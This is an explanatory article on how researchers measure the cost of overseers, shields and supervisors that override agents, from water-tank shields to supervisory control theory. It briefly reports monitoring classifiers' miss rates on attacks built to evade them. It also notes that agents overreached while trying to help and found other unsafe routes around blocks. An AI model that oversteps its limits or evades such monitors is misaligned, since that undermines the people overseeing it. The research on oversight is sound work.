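# Measuring the cost of overriding an agent

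## Agents, overseers and overrides

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to carry out a task. A program that drives a car is an agent, and so is a language model that edits files and runs commands on someone's computer. Because agents make mistakes, engineers often add an overseer, a person or component that checks each action the agent proposes and can change it before it is carried out. If the action that takes place differs from the one the agent proposed, the overseer has overridden the agent. Many papers call this an intervention.

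Overriding an agent prevents some harm, but it also has costs. A blocked command may have been the quickest way to finish the job, and a person who has to approve every step loses time and, eventually, attention. Researchers in runtime enforcement (the study of programs that police other programs while they run), control theory, game theory and machine learning have all tried to quantify the cost of overriding. They measure different things, but their measures share a set-up, most of which can be explained with the example of a water tank.

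### Agent and environment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a 100-litre hot-water tank. Every second, the agent observes the water level and either opens or closes the inlet valve. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. A heater keeps the water warm. Its energy consumption depends on the water level in a way the designers do not know, so the agent has to learn how to keep consumption low by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning.

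The agent's policy maps the history so far to an action, or to a probability for each action. A trace is the sequence of observations and actions in a run, such as "level 50, open; level 51, open; level 53, close". After each step the environment also returns a reward, a number that is higher when the step serves the task better. For the tank, the reward could be the negative of the energy consumed. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

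A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of such an environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next does not depend on how the agent reached its current state. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) drops that assumption and lets the environment, agent and overseer all depend on the whole trace. Language model agents need this wider definition because the next command may depend on anything earlier in the conversation.

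### What an overseer can do

An overseer usually passes the agent's action on. When it intervenes, it can block the action, replace it, add an action that the agent did not propose, halt the run, or hand the decision to a person. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an overseer for agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. This overseer suppresses tool calls that come too fast, removes suspicious text from a call's arguments, and inserts a request for the user's confirmation before high-risk operations.

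*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) catalogues the interfaces through which agents ask people for approval. The simplest offer only a choice between allow and deny, while some let the user edit the action before approving it. Approving an action unchanged is not an override, but it still takes the user's time.

Real overseers mix these responses. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second language model acts as a classifier and reviews commands that could do damage. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a refusal goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over, or the run ends if no person is available. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto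 mode would be the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. How much work a block wastes depends heavily on what follows it. A needless block in auto mode usually leads to one retry, whereas the same block could waste hours of work in a system that stopped immediately.

### Before the choice or after it

An overseer can also act before the agent chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues work with shields, which are overseers that a designer computes from a model of the environment and a formal rule. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. A post-posed shield waits for the agent's choice and substitutes a safe action if the choice is unsafe. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements the preemptive kind as a mask, which marks each available action as allowed or not. Constrained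 decoding is the counterpart for language models. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that rules out forbidden tool calls while the model is still generating them.

Suppose the tank is nearly full and the agent's policy favours opening the valve. A preemptive shield removes "open" from the agent's list of actions, while a post-posed shield lets the agent propose it and then keeps the valve shut. The valve stays shut either way, but only the post-posed shield leaves an override in the logs to count. Under the preemptive shield, the agent never proposes an action that differs from the executed one. Cano Córdoba gets round this by counting a preemptive shield as interfering whenever the agent, with all actions available, might have picked one that the shield removes. Measuring this requires running the policy again without the restriction.

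*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways to correct an agent's choice after it is made, replacement and projection. Replacement substitutes a safe action that need not be related to the proposed one, such as a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller. Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, so it needs a measure of distance. Distance is easy to define for steering angles, but there may be no such measure for a choice between deleting a file and sending an email. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly pairs projection with continuous actions and masks with discrete ones.

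Experiments seem to conflict on which position serves the task better, but the conflict is probably smaller than it looks because they introduced the overseer at different times. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents under a preemptive shield outperformed agents under a post-posed one on problems that included cruise control and an oil pump. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor, and replacement did best on average over five learning algorithms. The 2023 experiments added the post-posed shield only after training, when the agent might already have learned a strategy that the shield then kept interrupting, while Krasowski and colleagues trained their agents with the overseer in place.

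### "Never" and "eventually"

An overseer needs a rule to enforce. A safety rule requires that something never happens, such as the tank overflowing. A liveness rule requires that something eventually happens, such as the tank filling to 80 litres. Any violation of a safety rule shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. No finite sequence of steps can violate a liveness rule, because the required event may still happen. Adding a deadline turns a liveness rule into a safety rule. If the tank has to reach 80 litres within ten minutes, anyone can see after ten minutes whether it has failed.

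An overseer is sound if the actions that take place always satisfy the stated rule. To enforce a safety rule, it has to account for what could happen after each action. The tank's level must stay below 100 litres, and its valve must hold each position for at least three seconds because frequent switching wears it out. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute therefore prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second, with no outflow, would bring the level to 100. The shield thus overrides the agent while the tank still has room, to prevent an overflow that might not have happened, since the inflow could have been slower or the outflow greater.

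Liveness rules cause a different problem, because a sound overseer may have to override an agent that was going to obey the rule. Cano Córdoba gives the example of an agent with two actions, *a* and *b*, and a rule that *a* must occur at least once. An agent that always chose *b* would break the rule, so a sound overseer has to force *a* at some step. Whichever step that is, another agent could have chosen *b* up to that point and *a* straight afterwards, and the overseer would override that agent too. For safety rules, Cano Córdoba proves that if the overseer can see the full state and a sound overseer is possible, then there is one that never overrides an agent whose behaviour is already correct.

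### The four outcomes of a check

A rule is a proxy for harm, and it can forbid harmless actions or permit harmful ones. Scoring an overseer by harm gives each check one of four possible outcomes.

| | The action would have done harm | The action would have done no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The overseer blocks or changes it** | correct block | false block |
| **The overseer passes it** | missed harm | correct pass |

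The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the overseer blocks. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and recall is one minus this rate. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were harmful. Unlike the two error rates, precision depends directly on how common harmful actions are, which makes it easy to misread.

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode, on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work, and a false-negative rate of 17%, on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. If a fraction *p* of all actions is harmful, these figures give

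precision = 0.83*p* / (0.83*p* + 0.004(1 − *p*)).

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 83 of them. It also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Precision is therefore about 17% (the match with the false-negative rate is a coincidence), so roughly five in six blocked actions are harmless. With the same overseer, precision rises to 68% if one action in a hundred is harmful and falls to 2% if one in ten thousand is. A log of mostly needless blocks therefore reflects how rarely the agent attempts harmful actions as much as it reflects the overseer's accuracy.

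The false-negative rate also depends on the test. The 17% represents nine misses, all cases where an agent overreached while trying to help. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, the same classifier missed 5.7%. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported a 7% miss rate on attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had built to defeat the classifier. Anthropic had by then hardened the classifier against some of those attacks.

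A sound overseer misses no harm that its rule covers, but it can still produce any number of false blocks. Krasowski and colleagues explain that, to verify an action, the overseer typically computes a set of states that is certain to contain every state the action could lead to, and usually contains some it could not. The action fails the check if any state in the set is unsafe, even one that the action could never reach.

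Overseers that look equally safe can differ enormously in how many harmless actions they block. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied agents that change records in a database while others are changing them too. An agent may be about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. That is still safe if someone first adds an audit note to the record, but not if the validation fails. The study compared a guard that blocks if anything has changed, one that blocks if the record's version number has changed, and one that rechecks whether the conditions for a safe promotion hold. None of them let through an unsafe write in the main tests, but in 1,600 harmless cases the first blocked 100%, the second 80% and the third none. However, the third guard missed all five further hazards that its list of conditions did not cover.

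These rates describe single actions and may not carry over to whole tasks. Dantas and colleagues report a study in which overseers blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

### Two useless overseers

An overseer that passes everything has a false-positive rate of zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent follows any rule. The opposite extreme is an overseer that ignores the agent's proposal and always executes a safe action of its own. For the tank, a fixed controller that opened the valve at 10 litres and shut it at 50 would never let the tank overflow, and it would always hold the valve in each position for more than three seconds. It is sound for both of those rules, but it makes the agent pointless, because nothing the agent learned about the heater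 could save any energy. Cano Córdoba constructs both extremes formally and looks for an overseer between them that is sound and disturbs the agent as little as possible.

Researchers disagree about what it means to override an agent "as little as possible". In runtime enforcement, the aim is to disturb as little correct behaviour as possible. An ideal overseer is transparent, meaning that it leaves behaviour that already satisfies the rule unchanged. In game theory, the aim is to remove as few options as possible, so the better of two sound overseers is the more permissive one, which leaves the agent more of its possible actions. Control engineers tend to measure the override rate and the deviation between the proposed action and the executed one. Machine learning researchers usually measure task loss, the drop in expected performance that the overseer causes, which is negative when overrides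 help.

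## Leaving correct behaviour untouched

Runtime enforcement began in computer security, with overseers for programs that were not fully trusted, such as downloaded code. Users wanted an overseer to stop bad programs and otherwise go unnoticed. Researchers therefore first ask how an overseer affects an agent that would have obeyed the rule anyway, and ideally it has no effect. This standard requires no numerical penalties, reward function or estimate of how often agents misbehave. An overseer that meets it does so for every agent, including those not yet built.

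### Halting, suppressing and inserting

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider described the simplest overseer of this kind, the security automaton. In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker present it as a machine with a set of states and a table. If the table gives a next state for the current state and proposed action, the action goes ahead. If it has no entry, the machine ends the run.

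Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, in *A Modular Runtime Enforcement Model using Multi-Traces*, mention a rule that illustrates this. An agent that has read a secret file may not send anything over the network unless it first logs the send. The automaton starts in a state where all actions are allowed, and a read moves it to a second state, where it has no transition for "send". A log entry moves it to a third state, which allows one send and then returns it to the second. If the agent proposes "send, read, send", the automaton allows the first two actions and halts the run at the third.

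Security automata work by stopping an agent at its first bad action, so they can enforce only safety rules. They cannot enforce some safety rules, such as a rule that the agent must finish by noon, because no overseer can stop time from passing.

Bauer and colleagues gave the overseer less drastic powers than halting the run. A suppression automaton can drop an action and let the run continue, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows which rules each type can enforce.

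Even with these powers, the overseer doesn't know what the agent will do next. Suppose a program has acquired a resource that it must eventually release. If the overseer waits, the program may stop without releasing it. If the overseer inserts the release or halts the run, it may interfere with a program that was about to release the resource itself. Bauer and colleagues use this argument to prove that, when any sequence of actions is possible, an insertion automaton that leaves obedient programs alone can enforce only safety rules. The limit disappears if every program signals that it is about to stop, because the overseer can wait for the signal and insert the release then.

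Edit automata can also avoid the problem by holding actions back and releasing them once the run turns out to be legal. Taleb and colleagues point out that this may not be possible in practice. An agent that reads a file usually needs the contents before it can choose its next action, so holding back the read stops the work.

### What transparency leaves open

Runtime enforcement usually treats an overseer as a function *M* that turns each trace σ of proposed actions into a trace *M*(σ) of executed ones. Traces here contain only actions. If *P*(σ) means that σ satisfies the rule, the two standard requirements are:

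- *M* is sound if *P*(*M*(σ)) holds for every σ.
- *M* is transparent if *M*(σ) = σ for every σ that satisfies *P*.

Transparency places no condition on a trace that breaks the rule, and soundness accepts any legal trace as a replacement. For example, the trace "send, read, send" breaks the logging rule because the last send has no log entry, and both properties allow an overseer to replace it with any legal trace.

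| Correction | Executed actions |
|---|---|
| Drop the last send | send, read |
| Insert a log entry | send, read, log, send |
| Drop the read | send, send |
| Delete the whole trace | none |

Each correction satisfies soundness and transparency, as long as the overseer leaves legal traces unchanged. The last one discards two good actions because one log entry is missing. Replacing the trace with fifty log entries would also satisfy both.

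An overseer that has to decide on each action immediately has less freedom. It must let "send, read" through because that trace is legal, and it cannot go back later and drop the read. But once the trace turns illegal, it can block everything from that point on. Under a safety rule, no continuation of an illegal trace is legal, so transparency never applies to that run again. After a single slip at step 3, the overseer could block a thousand correct steps and still count as transparent.

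Transparency also depends on how well the rule matches the harm. If the secret file is an empty test file, blocking the send is a false block, but a transparent overseer may still block it.

### Ranking and pricing corrections

One repair is to rank the possible corrections, which Bauer and colleagues already did in a simple way. They preferred the automaton that accepts more sequences unchanged and broke ties by average edit distance, where edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the proposed trace into the executed one.

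Khoury and colleagues later proposed an ordering on traces that is separate from the rule. As Taleb and colleagues describe it, a rule might require users to give back every resource they acquire, and an overseer could enforce it by taking a resource from one user and giving it to another. The ordering could then favour corrections that share the resource fairly, or ones that keep it from standing idle. Taleb and colleagues built a system around this idea. It generates every correction the overseer is permitted to make, discards those that break the rule and picks the one that comes highest in the ordering, which someone still has to supply.

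Drábik, Martinelli and Morisset (2013), in *Cost-Aware Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies*, assign a cost to each edit instead. Their example is a museum that admits children only if a guard is already inside. Visitors arrive one at a time, and the overseer has to decide on each immediately. Letting someone in has a cost of 0, turning away a child 3, turning away an adult or a guard 4, and sending in an extra guard 5.

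If two children arrive at an unguarded museum, turning both away has a cost of 6. Sending in a guard before the first child has a cost of 5, and both children get to see the museum. Inserting an action therefore has a lower total cost here than suppressing two, although insertion has the highest cost of any single edit on the list. With only one child, suppression has the lower cost, at 3 compared with 5 for insertion.

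Drábik and colleagues compare overseers in two ways. In the stricter comparison, one overseer beats another if it costs no more on any trace and less on at least one. Neither museum policy beats the other in this sense, because each costs less on some traces. The second comparison uses the average cost over a set of traces. Suppose each turn is equally likely to bring an adult, a child, a guard or nobody. The overseer that turns children away incurs a cost of 3 for each child who arrives before any guard, so its expected cost over *n* turns is 3(1 − 0.75ⁿ). The overseer that sends in a guard incurs a cost of 5 at most once, if a child arrives before any guard, so its expected cost is 2.5(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Turning children away has the lower expected cost for up to five turns (2.29 against 2.42 at five), and sending in a guard has the lower expected cost from six turns onwards.

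A mixture of the two policies does better than either. When an unguarded child arrives, the overseer sends in a guard if enough turns remain and otherwise turns the child away. Drábik and colleagues set the switch at six remaining turns, including the current one, because the two averages cross there. But the overseer only makes this decision when a child is already at the door. With five turns left, sending in a guard then costs 5 and turning children away has an expected cost of 5.05, so the overseer should still send in a guard and switch one turn later.

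### Does the cheapest overseer leave correct behaviour alone?

Drábik and colleagues also use costs to justify transparency. They state that an overseer is transparent if no other sound overseer beats it in the strict, trace-by-trace comparison. They assume that the rule is a safety rule, that the overseer is sound and decides on each action as it arrives, and that letting an action through costs strictly less than doing anything else with it. The last assumption is essential because if blocking cost the least, the best overseer would block everything. The converse is false because a transparent overseer can still correct bad traces at a high cost.

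The result appears to need the further assumption that an early edit to the trace never avoids a more costly one later. Suppose an agent may publish a file it has changed only if it made a backup before the first change. Inserting a backup costs 1, and every other edit to the trace, including blocking the publication, costs at least 3. Changing the file is legal, so a transparent overseer lets the agent do so without a backup. If the agent then tries to publish, it is too late for a backup, and stopping it costs at least 3. A second overseer always inserts a backup before the first change, at a cost of 1 whether or not the agent later tries to publish. Any overseer that avoids this cost when the agent only changes the file incurs a cost of at least 3 when the agent also tries to publish, so none does better than the second overseer on every trace. But the second overseer is not transparent,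 because it edits legal behaviour. Its average cost is also lower than the transparent overseer's if the agent tries to publish more than a third of the files it changes.

This is a valid objection to using transparency as the only measure of cost. A small, routine precaution imposed on everyone can have a lower cost than leaving everyone alone and intervening heavily when something goes wrong, but transparency rules out the precaution regardless of cost.

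### Going back to normal after a mistake

Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, in *On bidirectional enforcement*, deal with the gap by making transparency apply again after a mistake. In their example, a server should accept a request, send one answer and then write a log entry, but a faulty version sometimes answers twice. Two possible overseers both drop the second answer. One then keeps blocking the server's output and new requests, while the other lets the log entry and later requests through. Both are transparent, because neither changes the behaviour of a server that works properly.

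Only the second overseer satisfies what Aceto and colleagues call eventual transparency. Under this requirement, if the server reaches a point, after some corrections, from which it would satisfy the rest of the rule by itself, the overseer has to leave it alone from then on. Ordinary transparency is the special case in which the server is at such a point from the start.

Aceto and colleagues compare overseers that pass this test by counting the actions each one removes, adds or changes. If the overseer leaves the server stuck, every remaining action counts too. They apply the measure to a run of five visible actions with two mistakes (a second request accepted too early and a duplicate answer). An overseer that blocks the server from the start scores 5. One that gets stuck at the first mistake scores 4, and one that repairs each mistake and moves on scores 2.

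An overseer is optimal if it is sound and eventually transparent, and no other such overseer makes fewer modifications on any run. It is compared only with overseers that have the same kinds of power or fewer, since an overseer that can add actions may need fewer modifications than one that can only remove them. Aceto and colleagues give a procedure that turns any rule written in a particular logic for safety rules into an optimal overseer. The designer has to provide a finite list of the server's input channels in advance, because otherwise the overseer might need a separate instruction for each of infinitely many channels.

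The count needs no prices, but it treats a dropped log entry and a dropped payment as equally bad.

### Comparing shields agent by agent

Shields raise a further difficulty because what happens depends on the environment as well as the agent. Cano Córdoba therefore compares shields separately for each agent. A shield's interference set for an agent contains every history at which the agent might propose an action that the shield would not allow. A shield is minimally correct if it is sound and, for every agent, its interference set lies inside that of every other sound shield. This is much stronger than having the lowest override rate, because the shield may interfere with an agent at a given history only if every other sound shield would too.

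A minimally correct shield never interferes with a correct agent. For any correct agent, we can build a shield that allows exactly the actions the agent might choose and replaces any other action with one of them. This shield is sound and never interferes with the agent, so its interference set is empty. The minimally correct shield's interference set must lie inside this one, so it is also empty.

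There is also at most one such shield. If there were two, each one's interference sets would lie inside the other's, so the sets would be identical for every agent. For any history and any action, some agent proposes that action at that point, so both shields must block the same actions at the same points. Two post-posed shields can still differ in which actions they substitute.

Whether an agent is "correct" in this sense depends on everything it might cause, including outcomes that luck prevented. In the water tank example, the shield stops the agent from opening the valve at 94 litres. If the inflow in that run was slow enough, opening the valve would have been fine. By Cano Córdoba's definition, the shield still has not interfered with a correct agent, because opening the valve at that level could cause an overflow. With a cautious model of the environment, this measure can therefore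 leave out many overrides, even though the agent still loses something from them.

For safety rules with full observation, a minimally correct shield exists whenever a sound one does. It allows every action after which the agent can still be kept safe, which game theorists call the maximally permissive strategy. Other rules may not have one. For example, if the rule is that action *a* must occur at least once, any sound shield has to force *a* at some step, which interferes with agents that would have chosen *a* just afterwards. Waiting longer interferes with fewer of these agents, but some would always have chosen *a* later still. Since a minimally correct shield never interferes with a correct agent, none exists for this rule. Bauer and colleagues' program that may or may not release its resource poses the same problem.

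The definition's second drawback, Cano Córdoba notes, is that it gives every interference the same importance. A designer can instead assign each interference a penalty and minimise the total penalty, or combine interference with performance in a weighted sum.

### How quickly a shield hands back control

An interference set records where a shield might step in, but not for how long. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced a measure of this duration for controllers that produce an output at every step. After the controller makes a mistake, a *k*-stabilizing shield may keep changing its outputs for at most *k* consecutive steps before handing back control, provided the controller makes no further mistakes.

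For some rules no finite *k* is enough, because a single mistake can lead to an unlimited number of overrides. Suppose a controller has to open exactly one of two doors at the first step and keep using that door for ever. It opens both, so the shield closes the right-hand door. The controller then uses only the right-hand door, as if it had chosen that one. Because the shield has already selected the left-hand door, it has to override every later step. If the shield had selected the right-hand door instead, the controller could have used only the left, with the same result.

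*Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (Pandya and Wakankar, 2020) compares several kinds of shield on two measures. The first is the long-run probability that the shield leaves a step unchanged. The second, worst-case burst-deviation latency, is the largest number of consecutive steps that the shield can change while the controller is obeying the rule. In the test, the controller has to reach a target within five steps of each request, and a second condition has to hold until it does.

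| Shield | Steps left unchanged | Longest burst while the controller obeys |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on overrides | 25% | unlimited |
| *k*-stabilizing, *k* = 3 | 60% | 3 steps |
| *k*-stabilizing, *k* = 1 | 71% | 1 step |
| Fewest changes at the current step | 83% | 0 |
| Fewest expected changes, looking 10 steps ahead | 86% | 0 |

The last two rows came out the same whether or not the designers also imposed a *k*-stabilizing limit. Directly minimising changes made the limit unnecessary in this test, although Pandya and Wakankar stress that nothing guarantees this for other rules. The percentages are a poor guide to how much a shield would change a competent agent's behaviour. Pandya and Wakankar calculated them by assuming that all the shield's inputs are random, including the controller's outputs. A random controller breaks the rule very often, so the shield has far more to correct than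 it would with a controller that usually works.

### Small nudges for liveness rules

No shield is best for liveness rules, but a shield can still interfere very little. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for agents that choose their actions at random, with probabilities learned in training. This shield, called a STAR, changes the probabilities gradually instead of waiting and then forcing an action.

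An algorithm first identifies the unsafe actions, the actions the agent must eventually stop taking, and the groups of actions it must keep returning to. The shield sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero. For each action the agent must eventually stop taking, it subtracts γ from the action's weight for every time the agent has taken it. For each group, the shield counts how many times the agent could have taken an action from the group but didn't, and resets the count when the agent takes one. It adds γ times this count to the weight of each action in the group. The shield then rescales the weights to sum to one, removes any action with probability at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

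Suppose that action *a* must keep occurring, and that the agent chooses *a* with probability 0.1 and *b* with probability 0.9. Let γ be 0.01 and θ be 0.05. After the agent has passed up *a* *n* times in a row, the probability of *a* is

(0.1 + 0.01*n*) / (1 + 0.01*n*).

After 80 misses, *a* and *b* are equally likely. After 1,700, the probability of *b* falls to 0.05, so the shield removes *b* and *a* becomes certain. This agent would normally choose *a* long before then, so the shield hardly changes what it does. If an agent almost never chose *a*, the shield would push it more and more strongly towards *a* as the misses accumulated.

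Anand and colleagues prove two bounds on the interference. For any run length and any tolerance ε, some settings of γ and θ lower the probability of each history of that length by less than ε, as long as the history could still lead to a run that satisfies the rule. The second bound concerns the average interference over an infinite run. At each step, they measure the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the agent's probabilities and the shield's, and multiply it by a weight that can depend on the history. For any ε, some settings keep the expected long-run average below ε, but only if the rule involves no unsafe or must-stop actions. If the agent relies on an action that the shield has to remove, no setting can make that change small.

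These bounds are consistent with Cano Córdoba's proof. Every setting still interferes slightly with some agents that would have obeyed the rule, and there is always another setting that interferes less. A smaller γ reduces the interference but allows the agent to put off the required action for longer.

Anand and colleagues also show when small interference means a small loss of reward. If later rewards count for less, the loss can be made smaller than any ε, provided that the agent can satisfy the rule from every state. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, they prove the same for rules that require it to visit certain states again and again, but every state must also be reachable from every other. Otherwise, a single required visit could permanently cut the agent off from its best rewards.

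They tested the shield on 383 randomly generated grids, in which a robot collected rewards and also had to keep visiting a particular region. Raising γ made the robot visit the region more often and lowered its average reward. The average reward fell faster when the region was far from the rewards, because each visit took the robot away from them for longer.

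## Removing as few options as possible

Transparency protects agents that already obey the rule. Permissiveness, a standard used in game theory and supervisory control (a branch of control engineering), instead measures the freedom an overseer takes away, whatever the agent would have done with it. By this standard, a speed limiter set at 100 km/h takes freedom from a driver who never goes above 80.

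### Supervisory control

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a system such as a factory or a communication network as a source of events. A supervisor watches the events and can disable controllable ones, such as the start of a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown or the loss of a data packet. After each event, the supervisor decides which controllable events to allow next, so it acts before the agent chooses, like a preemptive shield.

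A supervisor could often satisfy the rule by disabling every controllable event. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) explains that the theory rules out this trivial answer by also requiring the controlled behaviour to be as rich as possible.

For example, suppose two machines deliver parts to a rack that has room for one part, and each machine can do only one job. The supervisor can prevent a machine from starting, but a running machine will deliver its part whether or not there is room. The events are start 1, start 2, finish 1 and finish 2, and the rack must never receive a second part.

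Thirteen sequences of events obey this rule, including the empty sequence, but the supervisor cannot allow all of them. After "start 1, start 2, finish 1", the rack is full and nothing can prevent finish 2. Ramadge and Wonham's central definition captures the problem. Let *L* be the set of all sequences the system can produce, and let *K* be a set of sequences a designer wants to allow, together with all their beginnings. *K* is controllable if, for every sequence *s* in *K* and every uncontrollable event *u*,

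if *su* is in *L*, then *su* is in *K*.

We find the largest controllable set by removing every sequence that an uncontrollable event could extend to one outside the set, and repeating until there are none left to remove. The first pass removes the six sequences in which both machines have started and one has finished. The second pass removes "start 1, start 2" and "start 2, start 1", because any finish leads to a sequence that the first pass removed. Five sequences remain: the empty one, "start 1", "start 2", "start 1, finish 1" and "start 2, finish 2". The supervisor lets either machine start and then blocks the other from starting.

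There is always a single largest controllable set that obeys the rule. Two stricter supervisors could each reserve the rack for one machine, and their behaviours together make up the same five sequences. Any union of controllable sets is also controllable, because each sequence in the union comes from one of the original sets, which already contains all of that sequence's uncontrollable continuations. The union of all the controllable sets that obey the rule is therefore the largest one. Ramadge and Wonham describe it as "minimally restrictive".

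Their own example is a factory with two machines that feed a larger buffer and a third that empties it. To prevent an overflow, the supervisor subtracts the number of feeder machines at work from the number of free slots, and blocks new starts when the result is zero. Some blocks turn out to be unnecessary, because a machine can break down and discard its part. The supervisor still counts as minimally restrictive, since it had no way to predict the breakdown.

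Another of their examples involves a cat and a mouse in a maze of one-way doors, all but one of which the supervisor can close. The two animals must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The most permissive supervisor lets either animal leave first. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse into the rooms from which it can get back. A stricter supervisor could satisfy both conditions by always keeping the mouse in its room, but it would then be deciding which animal may leave, which the conditions don't require.

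The computation is manageable for small systems. If the models of the system and of the desired behaviour have *m* and *n* states, the algorithm needs at most *mn* passes, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten machines with five states each have almost 10 million joint states.

Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor can only disable events. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the theory to supervisors that can also make events happen and proves that there is still a unique largest solution. In the factory, such a supervisor might be able to start the third machine to make room in the buffer, and then allow a start it would otherwise have to block.

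### Events the supervisor cannot see

Uniqueness can disappear if the supervisor sees only some of the events. Suppose that, in the rack example, the supervisor can lock each machine's start button but sees only the finished parts arrive, not the button presses. If it leaves both buttons unlocked, both machines may start before the first part arrives, so it has to lock one button or the other from the beginning.

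Locking button 2 allows "start 1, finish 1", and locking button 1 allows "start 2, finish 2". Neither supervisor is more permissive than the other, and no supervisor can allow both behaviours, so there are two maximal solutions but no largest one.

The general condition is observability, which a set of sequences satisfies if the supervisor never needs to make different decisions after two sequences that look the same to it. According to *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026), a traditional supervisor can produce exactly the specified behaviour if and only if that behaviour is controllable and observable. Unlike controllability, observability can fail when we combine two observable sets. Wonham and colleagues add that settling for any maximal solution is little help in practice, since a designer generally doesn't know where to look for one.

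Researchers have restored uniqueness by imposing stricter conditions. One of these, normality, in effect lets the supervisor disable an event only if it can also observe it. In the rack example this leaves no solution, because the supervisor can't observe either start. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) introduced a weaker condition that also guarantees a unique largest solution. It requires the supervisor's decisions to also suit sequences in a wider reference set, even ones that the supervisor never allows. If the reference set contains everything the rack rule permits, the supervisor can unlock button 1 only if doing so would be safe with machine 2 already running, even though it has locked button 2. The unique solution is to lock both buttons, so neither machine can run.

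### Strategies that allow several actions

Game theorists model the same problem as a game between a controller and its environment. An ordinary strategy specifies one action for the controller to take in each state, while a multi-strategy specifies a set of permitted actions. A multi-strategy is winning if the rule holds whichever permitted actions the controller takes and whatever the environment does. A preemptive shield is a multi-strategy that an overseer imposes on an agent.

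A standard procedure computes the most permissive winning multi-strategy for a safety rule. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots. The procedure starts with all the safe states and discards any state in which every action might lead outside the set. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking. The remaining states form the winning region, and the multi-strategy permits every action that is certain to keep the agent within it.

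No winning multi-strategy can permit any other actions, because they might lead to a state where the environment can force a violation. Permitting all the remaining actions at once is safe, because each leads to another state in the winning region. The controller can switch between strategies any number of times without breaking the rule.

Switching between strategies can break a liveness rule. Suppose an agent starts in room A and must eventually reach room B. At each step in A, it can stay or move to B. For any number *n*, a multi-strategy that lets the agent stay *n* times and then forces it to move is winning. But one that allows *n* + 1 stays is more permissive, so none of them is the most permissive. A multi-strategy that allowed every finite number of stays would also let the agent stay forever. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) use a similar game in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement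 learning with temporal logic constraints* to show that there may also be no best strategy with finite memory. If the agent earns a reward for each step in A and nothing in B, it can always earn more by leaving one step later.

Ramadge and Wonham found the same obstacle when they extended their theory to infinite sequences of events. A union of finitely many controllable sets is still controllable, but a union of infinitely many may not be. In the two-room game, combining the limits of 5, 10 and 20 stays gives a limit of 20, but combining all the finite limits gives no limit.

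### Putting a price on removed options

Inclusion counts one multi-strategy as more permissive than another if it allows everything the other does. This often fails to rank them, because each may permit something the other forbids, and for some rules there is no most permissive one. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) instead assigns a penalty to each option that a multi-strategy removes. These penalties are averaged per step over an infinite run, and the most permissive multi-strategy is the one with the lowest average. The paper proves that such a multi-strategy exists for a broad class of rules, including rules that require the agent to visit a state again and again.

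Suppose the agent can now return from B to A, and has to keep visiting B for ever. The overseer removes "stay" only after the agent has stayed *k* times in a row, and each removal incurs a penalty of 1. If the agent stays whenever it can, this happens once every *k* + 2 steps (*k* stays, the forced move and the return). If the overseer raises *k* by one after every visit, the average penalty per step falls towards zero, even though the overseer never stops intervening. This is optimal, but the overseer has to remember an ever larger number.

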